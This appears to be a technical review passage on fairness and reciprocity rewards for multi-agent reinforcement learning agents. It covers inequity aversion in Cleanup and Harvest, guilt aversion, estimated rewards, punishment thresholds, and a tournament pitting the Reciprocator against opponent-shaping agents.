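An inequity-averse agent only needs to know what everyone has earned, whereas an imitator or a Reciprocator needs some score for what a partner has done. The inequity-averse agent loses reward when it earns less or more than the others. In games like Cleanup, free riders usually earn more than the players who do the work, so this agent may treat free riders badly and cooperators well, much as a reciprocator would. But incomes can also differ for reasons unrelated to anyone's behavior.

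### The penalty

The idea comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, who wanted to explain why people share fairly in some economic experiments and behave selfishly in others. If the members of a group of $N$ end up with incomes $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the utility of player $i$ is

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j, 0).$$

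The weight $\alpha$ sets how much a player minds being behind (disadvantageous inequity), and $\beta$ how much it minds being ahead (advantageous inequity). Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that $\beta$ is below 1. With two players and a $\beta$ of 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With a $\beta$ of 1, the player would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce its lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible.

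In the model, $\alpha$ has no upper limit. A player who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so costs the other player more than $(1+\alpha)/\alpha$ dollars, so a player with an $\alpha$ of 4 will pay a dollar to destroy more than \$1.25 of the other player's money.

For games with many steps, Hughes and colleagues compare smoothed incomes, the running totals in which old rewards fade. At each step the agent trains on

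$$\hat r_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha\,\text{behind}_i^t - \beta\,\text{ahead}_i^t .$$

The quantity $\text{behind}_i^t$ is the average amount by which the other players' smoothed incomes exceed the agent's, counting zero for any player who has less. The quantity $\text{ahead}_i^t$ is calculated in the same way from the agent's leads over the others. The formula follows the restatement by Demir and colleagues because the original has a misprint in the last term.

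The agent pays the penalty again at every step while the gap lasts, so a small weight can add up to a large one. Demir and colleagues use a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and a smoothing factor $\lambda$ of 0.9. Suppose an agent that is already ahead of everyone eats an apple and stays ahead. The apple gives it 1 point at once, but adds 1 to its lead at that step, 0.89 at the next, 0.79 at the one after, and so on. The extra penalty, discounted, comes to

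$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma^2\lambda} \approx 8.5\,\beta .$$

With a $\beta$ of 0.05, as in the Harvest experiments, eating the apple incurs a penalty of 0.42 points but is still worthwhile. If $\beta$ is above about 0.12, the agent does better by leaving the apple, which is equivalent to throwing away a dollar.

### When incomes reveal conduct

Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as before, but one player moves second, after seeing the first player's choice. If the first player cooperated and the second does too, both get −1. If the second defects instead, it gets 0 but ends up 3 points ahead, so its utility is $-3\beta$. It therefore cooperates if $\beta$ is above one third. If the first player defected, the second player's utility is $-3-3\alpha$ from cooperating and −2 from defecting, so it defects.

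The second player does what tit-for-tat would do, without keeping any record of helpful acts. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, the journal version of Fehr and Schmidt's paper, points out that a purely selfish first player who expects this response will cooperate. The paper cites experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who had to choose simultaneously.

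Comparing incomes works here because the players start with equal incomes and only their own choices affect the payoffs. The gap between them then shows exactly what the first player did.

Cleanup is a less clear case. Suppose player A has cleaned part of the river, has earned 4 points, and can fine player B. The fine takes 1 point from A and 50 from B. Suppose also that A has an $\alpha$ of 5 and a $\beta$ of 0.05, the values that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results, and that we apply the formula once, to the two players' total incomes.

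| What B did | B's income | A's utility if it does nothing | A's utility if it fines B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed among the apples while A cleaned | 10 | −26 | 0.85 |
| Cleaned as much as A, but found more apples | 10 | −26 | 0.85 |
| Never cleaned, and found few apples | 4 | 4 | 0.55 |

In the first row, envy makes a cooperator punish a free rider. But envy also gives A the same reason to fine the lucky cooperator in the second row, and no reason to fine the unlucky free rider in the third.

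Hughes and colleagues' agents harmed and helped players who had done nothing to deserve it. In a game called Take apples, two players sit in separate rooms, and one starts with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer player can press a button that removes all the apples the richer one has not yet collected. Pressing it gains the poorer player nothing. Selfish agents didn't press it, but agents averse to being behind did. In two companion games, the better-off player could send apples to the other room, and agents averse to being ahead did so, even when the apples came out of their own supply.

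Inequity aversion passes the test for a reciprocity reward when the partner's earlier conduct has changed somebody's income. A partner that has just grabbed apples has a higher smoothed income, so an envious agent gets less reward for helping it and more for fining it. Apples that the partner found by luck have the same effect, so inequity aversion is a reciprocity reward only to the extent that bad conduct in the game leads to higher incomes than good conduct.

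### Intentions and expectations

Some economists think people respond to the motives behind deeds rather than to the deeds themselves. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, starts from the observation that people will sacrifice to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind, and that they do less of both as the sacrifice gets bigger.

Rabin's example is a couple choosing between opera and boxing. The man prefers opera and the woman prefers boxing, but an evening at separate events is worth nothing to either. If she goes to the boxing because she expects him to be there, she is simply meeting him, and he does best to go too. If she goes although she expects him to be at the opera, she is giving up her own evening to spoil his, and if he resents this enough he will stay at the opera to spoil hers. Her action and the payoffs open to him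 are the same in both cases, but his belief about what she expected is different. Rabin concludes that no set of payoffs attached to actions alone can capture both reactions.

In Rabin's model, a player's utility includes the kindness it believes it is receiving multiplied by the kindness it gives. The product is positive when both are kind or both are unkind. The Reciprocator's reward has the same structure, since it is the agent's balance multiplied by its influence on the partner. But it depends only on the effects of the partner's acts, not on what the partner expected those acts to do. In Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher's *A Theory of Reciprocity* (2006), an act's kindness depends on both its consequences and the intention behind it.

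Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter, but they left them out of their model because a theory that includes players' beliefs about each other's beliefs is much harder to apply. They also wanted to analyse markets and larger groups, and Rabin's theory of this kind covers only two players who each choose once. Designers of learning agents face a similar choice, since it is harder to work out what each of five players meant than to compare their incomes at every step.

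One group has nevertheless built beliefs into an agent's reward. In Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, an agent loses reward if its partner ends up with less than the agent thinks the partner was expecting:

$$r_{\text{guilt}} = -\theta\,\max(0,\; \phi_j - r_j)$$

Here $r_j$ is the partner's payoff and $\theta$ is the agent's sensitivity to guilt. The partner's expected payoff, $\phi_j$, depends on the agent's estimates of how likely the partner is to cooperate and how likely the partner thinks the agent is to cooperate.

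They tested this in a Stag Hunt on a 4×4 grid. Two hunters who catch the stag together get 4 each, two who both catch hares get 2 each, and a player who catches a hare alone gets 3 while the other gets 0. If the agent puts both probabilities at 90%, it thinks its partner expects to get 3.53. If both then catch hares, their incomes are equal, so inequity aversion adds no penalty, but a guilt-averse agent loses $1.53\,\theta$ for letting its partner down.

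That difference may explain the results. When the hunters started near the stag, guilt-averse and inequity-averse agents learned to hunt it about equally well. When they started near the hares, the guilt-averse agents learned faster. Selfish learners failed from both starting points. The test was fairly easy, though, because a player in a Stag Hunt gains nothing by exploiting a cooperator, and the program gave the agents a record of whether each player had cooperated after every episode.

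Guilt aversion can encourage an agent to return a partner's cooperation, but it never rewards the agent for harming a partner, whatever the partner has done. If a partner seems to trust the agent, a record of cooperation raises what the partner can expect, which increases the agent's guilt penalty for disappointing the partner.

### Being ahead in Cleanup, being behind in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest, testing the two halves of the penalty separately. Each half solved a different game and had little effect on the other.

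In Cleanup, when all five agents were averse to being ahead, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned far more than a group of selfish learners. An agent that eats while others clean gets ahead of them, and it can quickly reduce its lead by cleaning, because that grows apples for everyone else. Aversion to being behind didn't help, because it gives an agent a reason to fine free riders, but a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

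In Harvest, aversion to being ahead brought only a small improvement. Who is ahead depends on where the apples are, which changes quickly, so the penalty is a poor guide to who is overharvesting. Aversion to being behind brought a large improvement, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined players while they were eating fast, and the group's apples lasted.

Policing was very wasteful because each hit cancelled the value of 51 apples. Inequity-averse groups ate far more apples than selfish groups, but lost much of the reward to fines.

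*A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* analyzes a public goods game where each unit contributed returns $q$ to every member. Players with $q + \beta < 1$ never contribute, where $\beta$ measures how much a player dislikes earning more than others. With five members and a $q$ of 0.4, one such player is enough to make zero contributions by everyone the only equilibrium, because the others would dislike earning less than that player. In the experiments the paper collects, 73% of 1,042 people contributed nothing in the last round.

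If players can pay to punish each other, a single enforcer may be enough to keep everyone contributing. Let $c$ be the cost of taking one point from another player. The enforcer's threat is credible if

$$c < \frac{\alpha}{(N-1)(1+\alpha)} .$$

The beam in Harvest has a $c$ of 0.02, so in a group of five any $\alpha$ above 0.09 would be enough. Hughes and colleagues used 5. The comparison is loose because the theorem also requires the enforcer to dislike being ahead strongly enough to contribute when everyone else does, and learning agents may not find an equilibrium even if one exists. Still, it suggests that one enforcer could police Harvest largely because fining took so little reward from the enforcer. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment with people, about 80% contributed everything in the last round when punishment was available.

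Agents that are averse only to being ahead are easy to exploit, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. A selfish agent that joins a group of them can eat while the others clean. The others are not ahead of the selfish agent, so their penalty gives them no reason to withhold cooperation or, as a Reciprocator would, to retaliate. This is why nearly the whole group needs to share the aversion.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared, both for aversion to being ahead in Cleanup and for aversion to being behind in Harvest. They had expected this, because they see the penalty as an early warning. The harm from overharvesting comes too late for a learner to trace it to its cause, whereas incomes become unequal as soon as someone starts to take too much.

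This is good evidence that timing matters, but it also means some of the benefit may not come from reciprocity. An agent that gets an immediate penalty for eating too much can learn restraint even if no other player ever responds.

The early-warning effect also depends on what the other players do. A defector's lead over the group average is large when many players cooperate and close to zero when nearly everyone defects. Aversion to being ahead can therefore sustain cooperation once several agents happen to cooperate, but it gives a group of defectors almost no incentive to start. Hughes and colleagues think this is why the aversion works in Cleanup, where some agents cooperate early in training, but not in Harvest, where agents start by defecting.

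### Unequal players

All these agents had the same abilities and valued apples equally. In Demir and colleagues' version of Harvest, by contrast, ten agents shared the field, and an apple gave five of them 1.5 points and the other five 0.5. The agents could remove one another from the game for 25 steps. In Coins, one player earned 1.5 points per coin and the other 0.5. The high earner lost 3 points when the other player stole its coin, while the low earner lost 1.

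With the standard penalty, the low earners in Harvest stopped moving. If all ten agents pick apples at the same rate, then under Demir and colleagues' settings, including an $\alpha$ of 3, a low earner's penalty for being behind is about 30 times its reward from apples, although nobody has misbehaved.

In theory, this should make a low earner more eager to eat apples. An apple gives it only 0.5 points directly, but narrowing the gap adds about 7 more. The low earners gave up instead, perhaps because their penalty depended so heavily on the high earners' actions that it hid the effect of their own. The high earners then had the apples to themselves and made them last, so the group looked sustainable on one of the usual measures.

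Demir and colleagues also tested a reward based on *social value orientation*, a term psychologists use for how people weigh their own outcomes against others'. It turns the two incomes into an angle and penalises the agent for straying from a target:

$$\theta_i^t = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar e_{-i}^{\,t}}{e_i^t}\right), \qquad \hat r_i^t = r_i^t - w\,\big|\theta^{\text{target}} - \theta_i^t\big|$$

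Here $\bar e_{-i}$ is the other players' average smoothed income and $w$ is a weight. The angle is 45° if the agent earns as much as the others on average, and about 18° if it earns three times as much. A target of 45° therefore corresponds to equal incomes. The reward is reciprocal to the same limited extent as inequity aversion, because it responds to the partner's earlier conduct only through incomes.

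The angle becomes ambiguous when incomes can be negative. An agent that earns +1 while the others earn −1 gets −45°, and so does an agent that earns −1 while the others earn +1, although the first gains at the others' expense and the second makes a sacrifice.

In the unequal version of Harvest, this reward led low earners to attack high earners. Both types fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game, so the low earners must have been aiming at them. Removing a high earner narrows the income gap without anyone cooperating more. This is a practical case of the lucky cooperator in the table above, because the agents were punishing players for earning more.

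Demir and colleagues made three changes:

- They compared relative incomes, which place each player within its own range.
- They gave each type of agent its own weight on the penalty, usually a larger one for agents whose actions affect others more.
- They let agents see only the incomes of players in view. For everyone else, an agent relied on the latest estimates held by the players it could see.

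The low earners in Harvest then went back to picking apples, and the targeted attacks stopped. In Coins, both players learned to collect only their own colour, which the high earner had struggled to do under the standard penalty. The changes also helped when the players had unequal abilities. In one such version of Harvest, where five agents had a wider beam, the standard penalty had increased the gap in outcomes between them and the rest.

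Comparing incomes on each player's own scale is the natural explanation for the improvement, because it stops the penalty from treating a high-earning cooperator as a defector. It also brings the reward closer to reciprocity, since a player's income relative to its own range is a better indication of how it acted than its raw income. But Demir and colleagues tested the three changes together, often with weights several times larger than in the original penalty, so the experiments don't show how much each change contributed. They also set the weights by hand, which requires knowing in advance who has the advantage.

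### Combining fairness with altruism

An agent that only dislikes inequality has no objection to everyone being equally poor. Wei and colleagues, in their paper dated 2022 and posted online in July 2026, therefore combine fairness with altruism. For two players, the agent maximises

$$u = \big(\alpha\, R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\big)^{1/\rho},$$

where $R$ is a player's return from the present step onward. In this formula, $\alpha$ is the weight the agent puts on itself. When $\rho$ is 1, the utility is a plain weighted average of the two returns, and as $\rho$ falls, unequal returns are worth less. (The paper gives 0 as the value at which inequality stops mattering, but the formula makes it 1.)

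The Cleanup experiments used an $\alpha$ of 0.3 and a $\rho$ of 0.2. With these values, if the agent and its partner each get a return of 10, the agent's utility is 10. It drops to 7.1 if the agent gets 15 and its partner 5, and to 0.05 if the agent gets 20 and its partner nothing.

They trained pairs of agents ten times in their version of Cleanup with the unreliable cleaning beam, and counted an agent as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode:

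| Agents | Runs in which both cleaned | Group reward per step | Equality of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Shared group reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Selfish | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

In the inequity-averse pairs, one agent usually did all the cleaning. Wei and colleagues observed that the other agent limited the inequity mainly by leaving the cleaner some of the apples. With a reliable beam, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs under the combined reward and in three of ten under inequity aversion. The combined reward's lead was smaller than with an unreliable beam, perhaps because a single cleaner can keep up when its beam always works.

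Lowering the weight that agents put on themselves increased the total cleaning, although at the lowest weight one agent did most of it. Lowering $\rho$ left the total about the same but made the agents share the cleaning more evenly.

In Harvest, pairs with the combined reward earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.43 for inequity aversion and 0.49 for selfish learners. Wei and colleagues report this comparison from a single random starting point, so it is much weaker evidence than the Cleanup result. Most of the gain seems to have come from altruism, since in groups of five, changing $\rho$ made almost no difference until they set it to −10.

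This reward fails the test for reciprocity because it depends only on returns from the present step onward, so the partner's earlier actions don't affect what the agent gets for helping it now. Consistent with this, Wei and colleagues note that their agents tend not to punish free riders. They tested pairs in which both agents had the combined reward, but a selfish partner could probably take advantage of an agent that puts 70% of the weight on its partner's return.

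### Estimating other players' incomes

Every version so far gives the agent other players' actual rewards, or at least those of the players it can see. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, October 2026) removes that requirement. The agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies the same model to another player's observations and actions. If it has learned that eating an apple gives it 1 point, it assumes another player also gets 1 point for eating one. These estimates replace the true rewards in the smoothed incomes, and the rest of the formula stays the same. As with imitators, the method works best if the players are alike.

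Smoothed income counts only what a player has already earned, so an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even if it is about to eat the apples that grow as a result. Mohamed and colleagues therefore also add a *look-ahead*, in which the agent uses its own value estimates to judge how good the other player's position is. With the look-ahead, a cleaner gets credit for the apples it will eat itself but not for those it provides for others, so the agent is still comparing how well off the players are rather than what they did.

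Groups of five played Cleanup, and each figure is an average of eight training runs:

| Agents | Apples eaten by the group, less any fines | Return of the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |

The benevolent agents are rewarded when the others' average income rises, no matter who receives the increase. They produced the most but split into eaters and cleaners, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Agents with inequity aversion, estimated rewards and the look-ahead each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

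Surprisingly, agents did better with estimated rewards than with true ones, probably because of the look-ahead. Adding it roughly doubled what the inequity-averse groups with estimated rewards produced in Cleanup, so without it they would have earned less than the groups that saw true rewards. In those groups, an agent that had just eaten looked far ahead of one that was cleaning. When Mohamed and colleagues set a strong penalty on being ahead, the agents stopped eating altogether, so the researchers had to use a weak penalty to get any harvest.

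When agents could see only the 15×15 squares around them, the look-ahead made cooperation collapse in inequity-averse groups, although their reward estimates were as accurate as before. Each agent was judging other players' prospects from views of the map that it might never have had itself, and reacting to inequalities that didn't exist. Adding the look-ahead to agents that used true rewards instead of estimates also ruined their cooperation.

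In Harvest, with seven agents, inequity aversion did poorly. Groups that saw true rewards averaged −1,935 points, though results varied enormously between runs. Scores can fall below zero only because of fines. Groups that used estimated rewards and a weaker penalty for being behind earned 271, against 211 for selfish learners, but their poorest agent got almost nothing. A control group earned 302 with a reward that only rescaled each agent's own income. The large gains that Hughes and colleagues found in Harvest therefore seem to depend on the set-up, and rewarding agents for fining anyone ahead of them can do more harm than the overharvesting it is meant to prevent.

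A third game, Escape Room, exposes a different weakness in the method. Three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, so that the other two can leave and collect 10 points each. Inequity-averse agents reached the best possible total of 17 with both true and estimated rewards, but the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode. Smoothed incomes reset to zero each episode, so the reward doesn't depend on who pulled the lever in earlier ones. When Mohamed and colleagues added a ledger that carries over between episodes and discounts the gains of agents that have been ahead, the agents shared the job of pulling the lever in all eight runs, but the total fell to 13 because they had no way to know whose turn it was.

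They also tried Cleanup with unequal players, two of whom valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1. An agent that judges others by its own rewards can't detect this difference. If it values apples at 1 point, it assumes everyone else does too, so players who eat the same number of apples seem to get equal rewards, and a player who gets more from each apple no longer looks greedy. This avoids the mistake Demir and colleagues found, at least when players differ in what they get from an apple and not in what they can do. Using estimated rewards led to a more even division than using true rewards, with a similar total, although the two players who valued apples more still ended up with about twice the return of the others.

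## How partners without the reward respond, and who gains

A reciprocity reward changes how one agent is trained. Whether cooperation follows depends on the other player, who gets no extra reward for reciprocating and may not be learning.

### Four kinds of partner

Some partners defect whatever the agent does, so reciprocity can only limit its losses. In Axelrod's tournaments, players earned 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, and when only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator 0. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat playing 20 rounds against a constant defector is exploited only in the first round and finishes with 19 points to the defector's 24. An agent that retaliates against only half of the defections averages 9.5 points to the defector's 62.

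An imitator's penalty pushes it to defect when its partner always defects. A Reciprocator also ends up defecting, because its reciprocal reward fades when its partner is so predictable. Agents that are averse only to being ahead don't have this defence.

These rewards are meant for agents with selfish partners, because a strong enough reciprocator can make cooperation a selfish learner's best choice. The effect lasts only while the reciprocator is present. When Eccles and colleagues removed the reciprocating agents (imitators), the selfish learners (innovators) went back to selfish play.

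A copy of the agent has the same reward and can retaliate in the same way, so two copies can deter each other from defecting. But agents can earn the rewards for matching and for returning influence equally well through mutual harm or mutual help, so the outcome depends a lot on how the pair begins.

The hardest partner is a shaper, an agent trained to steer what others learn. A shaper treats its partner in whatever way earns the shaper the most reward, which usually means exploiting a selfish learner. Reciprocity can make exploitation less rewarding than cooperation. In the original experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the shaper M-FOS exploited a selfish learner heavily but earned only slightly more reward than the Reciprocator when the two were paired.

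### How strong reciprocity has to be

Suppose the agent always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and defects with probability $m$ after its partner defects. The partner has a discount factor of $d$, so it values a point next round at $d$ points now.

If the partner defects once and then goes back to cooperating, it gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round it cooperates with an agent that defects with probability $m$, and so expects to lose $3m$ points, which are worth $3dm$ now. Cooperation pays only if

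$$3dm \ge 2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad dm \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Defecting in every round is less tempting than defecting once. It beats constant cooperation only if $dm$ is below one half, so an agent that deters single defections also deters long runs of them.

With $m$ at 0.5, no partner is patient enough to prefer steady cooperation, because $d$ can't exceed 1. A partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5 points in one round and an average of 1.5 in the next, or 3.25 per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

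The required strength depends on the payoffs. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Foerster et al. and Zhou et al. used, defecting gains 1 point and retaliation takes away 2, so $dm$ only has to reach one half.

| Partner's discount factor $d$ | Lowest $m$ with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Lowest $m$ with payoffs 0, −1, −2, −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0.75 |
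| 0.5 | Impossible | 1 |

In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) analyzes how a partner should respond to tit-for-tat, where $m$ is 1. Because tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the partner's last one, the partner faces an ordinary one-player problem with two states, one where the agent is about to cooperate and one where it is about to defect. With a discount factor of 0.6, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 points, constant defection 6.5, and alternating 7.8, so the partner should alternate. With a discount factor of 0.8, the same strategies are worth 15, 9 and 13.9 points, so the partner should cooperate steadily.

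The experimenter chooses the discount factor. Garrido-Merchán points out that if agents defect below the threshold and cooperate above it, the experiment has measured the threshold rather than the quality of the learning method.

Harsher punishment lowers the threshold. With Axelrod's payoffs, a discount factor of one half is enough against *grim trigger*, which never cooperates again after a single defection. But a selfish learner would be unlikely to learn cooperation from grim trigger. It starts with more or less random play, so it almost always defects early in an episode, and after that it has nothing to gain from cooperating.

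### Why weak or unclear matching teaches little

The calculation so far assumes that the agent never defects unprovoked. If it also defects with probability $u$ after its partner has cooperated, only the difference between $m$ and $u$ teaches the partner anything, and the condition becomes

$$d\,(m-u) \ge \frac{2-u}{3}.$$

An agent that defects unprovoked 20% of the time must retaliate against at least 80% of its partner's defections, even if the partner is infinitely patient. An agent that is still learning or exploring at random may well fall short of that.

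The imitator in Coins seems to be close to the threshold for deterring theft. A theft gains 1 point and a theft in return takes away 2, so $dm$ must reach one half for retaliation to offset the gain. After a single theft by the innovator, retaliating lowers the imitator's penalty for about 13 steps. A coin of the innovator's colour appears in about 5% of steps, so the chance that at least one appears in that time is only 49%. This is a rough estimate, since coins already on the grid make retaliation easier, distance makes it harder, and repeated thefts extend the period. It would help explain why Eccles and colleagues saw only partial cooperation in Coins.

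Retaliation also deters the partner less the longer it is delayed. With the discount factor of 0.96 per step that Zhou and colleagues used in Coins, even certain retaliation deters the partner from stealing a coin only if it comes within 16 steps of the theft.

A graded response can work if the small reactions add up. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, study players who respond to their partner's last $n$ moves. Cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives the other $b$, and nobody discounts the future. For players who respond only to the number of defections they remember, full cooperation is stable if each remembered defection lowers their chance of cooperating by at least

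$$\frac{c}{nb}.$$

If $c/b$ is one half and the player remembers 10 rounds, each defection by the partner needs to lower the player's probability of cooperating by only 5 percentage points. The defection stays in memory for 10 rounds, so the partner loses as much in total as it would from a 50-point drop lasting one round.

A partner that discounts the future needs a larger total response, because later reactions count for less. With a discount factor of 0.96, the same response spread over 10 rounds counts for about a fifth less. Spreading the response out may also make it much harder to learn from, because a drop of 5 percentage points is difficult to detect in a noisy game.

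All these thresholds identify the partner's best reply, but they don't guarantee that the partner will find it. The partner has to encounter both kinds of response, learn that they depend on its own moves, and change its policy before the agent's policy changes too. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* shows that people can respond very differently to incentives of similar strength. Participants played against generous or extortionate computer strategies, all of which gave them about the same incentive to cooperate. The extortionate ones were built to take the larger share of any gains. People cooperated in 68% of rounds with the generous strategies and in 34% with the extortionate ones. They also learned to cooperate more with the generous strategies, from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten.

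### A tournament against stronger opponents

Lee and colleagues ran the broadest test of a reciprocity reward against partners that lack it, in tournaments meant to evaluate their own shaper, DUOS, which uses a learning rule discovered by training. The Reciprocator was one of DUOS's rivals in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma (with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0), Chicken, Stag Hunt and Coin Game, a small version of Coins.

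In the first three, each pair of agents played 50 matches of 20 rounds, keeping their policies from match to match and updating them in between. The whole series was repeated 128 times from fresh starting policies. An agent's score was its average reward per round, with every opponent counting equally and matches against copies of itself left out. Points from the first match, when a learner is still playing almost at random, counted as much as points from the last.

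Lee and colleagues tested whether each rival method matched its own paper's results before including it, using criteria set in advance. For the Reciprocator, they used the released code because the published formula had failed. Other methods were also hard to reproduce, and two opponent-shaping methods, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, failed and were left out.

The Reciprocator's check in Coin Game was uninformative. Selfish learners trained with it took coins of their own colour 62% of the time, well above the pass mark. But in one of two control runs, two selfish learners without a Reciprocator did so 53% of the time, which exceeded the limit set for such runs. Lee and colleagues included the Reciprocator in that game with a warning.

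After every match in the three simpler games, the program gave it the opponent's exact probabilities of cooperating and the opponent's payoffs. It could then play 2,048 unscored practice matches against that policy before each update, about two million rounds over the 50 matches. DUOS had only its own payoffs and what it saw in the scored matches.

To compare games with different payoffs, Lee and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the worst entrant in each game got 0 and the best got 1. They did the same for matches between copies.

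| Game | Reciprocator's average reward | Range across entrants | Scaled score | Rank | Scaled score against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.64 | 1.54 to 2.18 | 0.159 | 7th of 9 | 0.621 |
| Chicken | 1.56 | 1.34 to 1.56 | 1.000 | 1st of 7 | 0.804 |
| Stag Hunt | 2.76 | 2.76 to 3.67 | 0 | 7th of 7 | 0 |
| Coin Game (per step) | −0.559 | −0.559 to 0.334 | 0 | 5th of 5 | 0.954 |

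In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Reciprocator did about as well as a selfish learner, which scored 0.150. All eight opponents earned more than the Reciprocator when playing it. M-FOS got 2.61 to its 1.55, and DUOS got 2.53 to its 1.82. The Reciprocator was still much harder to exploit than the selfish learner, which got 1.08 to M-FOS's 3.88 and 0.90 to DUOS's 3.96.

The pairing most damaging to the theory is with the selfish learner, which earned 1.93 to the Reciprocator's 1.08. These scores imply that the players cooperated together in at most an eighth of the rounds and both defected in about two thirds or slightly more. The Reciprocator's cooperation rate was 17 percentage points higher than its partner's. Over these 50 matches, the Reciprocator didn't teach the selfish learner to cooperate, and the selfish learner mildly exploited it.

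Against copies of themselves, Reciprocators had an average scaled score of 0.595, second among the five methods that played all four games. DUOS scored 0.971 and selfish learners 0.470. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two Reciprocators each earned at least about 2.2 points per round, compared with 3 for full cooperation. In Stag Hunt, they did worse than any other pair, including two selfish learners. A reward for returning harm could make it harder for a pair to recover from its first mistakes in a game that depends on early trust, though Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

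### What the scaled scores hide

The Reciprocator got a perfect score in Chicken, but its winning average of 1.56 points was only 0.22 above last place and about half of the 3 points each player gets when both swerve. In this version of the game, if only one player swerves, that player gets 1 point and the other gets 4. If both drive straight, they get nothing.

The Reciprocator came first partly by giving way. M-FOS and another shaper, SHAPER, drove straight almost all the time. The Reciprocator swerved in about 80% of its rounds with M-FOS and got 0.82 to M-FOS's 3.23. DUOS mostly kept going straight, crashed, and got 0.11. Giving way to a player who never does is sensible selfish play, not reciprocity. It is also what one would expect of a Reciprocator whose opponent has become too predictable to generate any reciprocal reward.

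An agent's scaled score also depends on which other agents are entered. Lee and colleagues first ran Chicken without SHAPER, and the Reciprocator came third with an average of 1.70 and a scaled score of 0.502. Adding SHAPER lowered its average to 1.56 but raised its scaled score to 1.000, because SHAPER lowered the averages of the two agents that had been ahead of the Reciprocator even more.

A high score against copies can also hide a poor result. In Coin Game, the best pair of copies in the tournament, two DUOS agents, earned only 0.014 points each per step. Judging from the other scores Lee and colleagues give, the Reciprocators' 0.954 corresponds to roughly zero points, which is what players get by picking up every coin regardless of colour.

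The zero in Stag Hunt, however, reflects a real failure. The Reciprocator outscored four of its six opponents in their matches, but all six scored lower with it than with any other partner.

### Why the results differ from the original ones

Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocator brought a selfish learner close to full cooperation, and the released code passed the reproduction check in the same kind of game. Something about the tournament must therefore have made it harder to teach partners to cooperate, and several differences could be responsible.

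The clearest difference in Coin Game is time. Each series lasted 16 episodes, whereas the original effect appeared after about 25. The Reciprocator's last place in that game is therefore weak evidence of what it can eventually teach its partners.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players probably learned at very different speeds. After each match, the selfish learner took one large step along the exact gradient of its expected score. The Reciprocator estimated its gradient from practice matches and took small steps, using a method that limits each change. In the original round robin, both players followed exact gradients. If the selfish learner settles on defection before the Reciprocator has learned to retaliate reliably, it gets no evidence that the Reciprocator's response depends on its own actions. The Stag Hunt scores are also consistent with an agent that starts out playing randomly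 and improves slowly.

The payoffs were also less favourable. With the selfish learner's discount factor of 0.96, the Reciprocator had to answer at least 69% of defections, compared with 52% under the original payoffs. The weight on the reciprocal reward also stayed at 5 in all three simpler games, though a weight that works well in one game may be far too high or too low in another. Because the reciprocal reward multiplies two influences, doubling every payoff in a game quadruples it but only doubles the game reward.

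Lee and colleagues didn't vary these factors one at a time, so it's unclear how much each one mattered. Their tournament is good evidence that the Reciprocator doesn't teach quickly or reliably with its original settings, but weaker evidence about what the reward could achieve with more time and tuning, which the original experiments came closer to measuring.

### Who pays for punishment

Suppose an agent and its partner are cooperating under Axelrod's payoffs and the partner defects once. If the agent lets it pass, the partner gains 2 points and the agent loses 3. If the agent retaliates once and both then go back to cooperating, the agent regains 2 points and the partner loses 3, so each ends up 1 point worse off than if both had kept cooperating.

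More generally, an agent that retaliates with probability $m$ leaves the two players with average changes of

$$\text{partner: } 2-3m, \qquad \text{agent: } -3+2m .$$

The minimum punishment strength needed to deter a very patient partner is $m = 2/3$. At that strength, a partner that defects breaks even and the agent loses 1.67 points, which is the whole loss from the defection. Under tit-for-tat, the two players split the loss evenly. Their combined loss is $1+m$ points, so harder punishment always increases the loss from a given defection and is worthwhile only if it prevents enough later ones.

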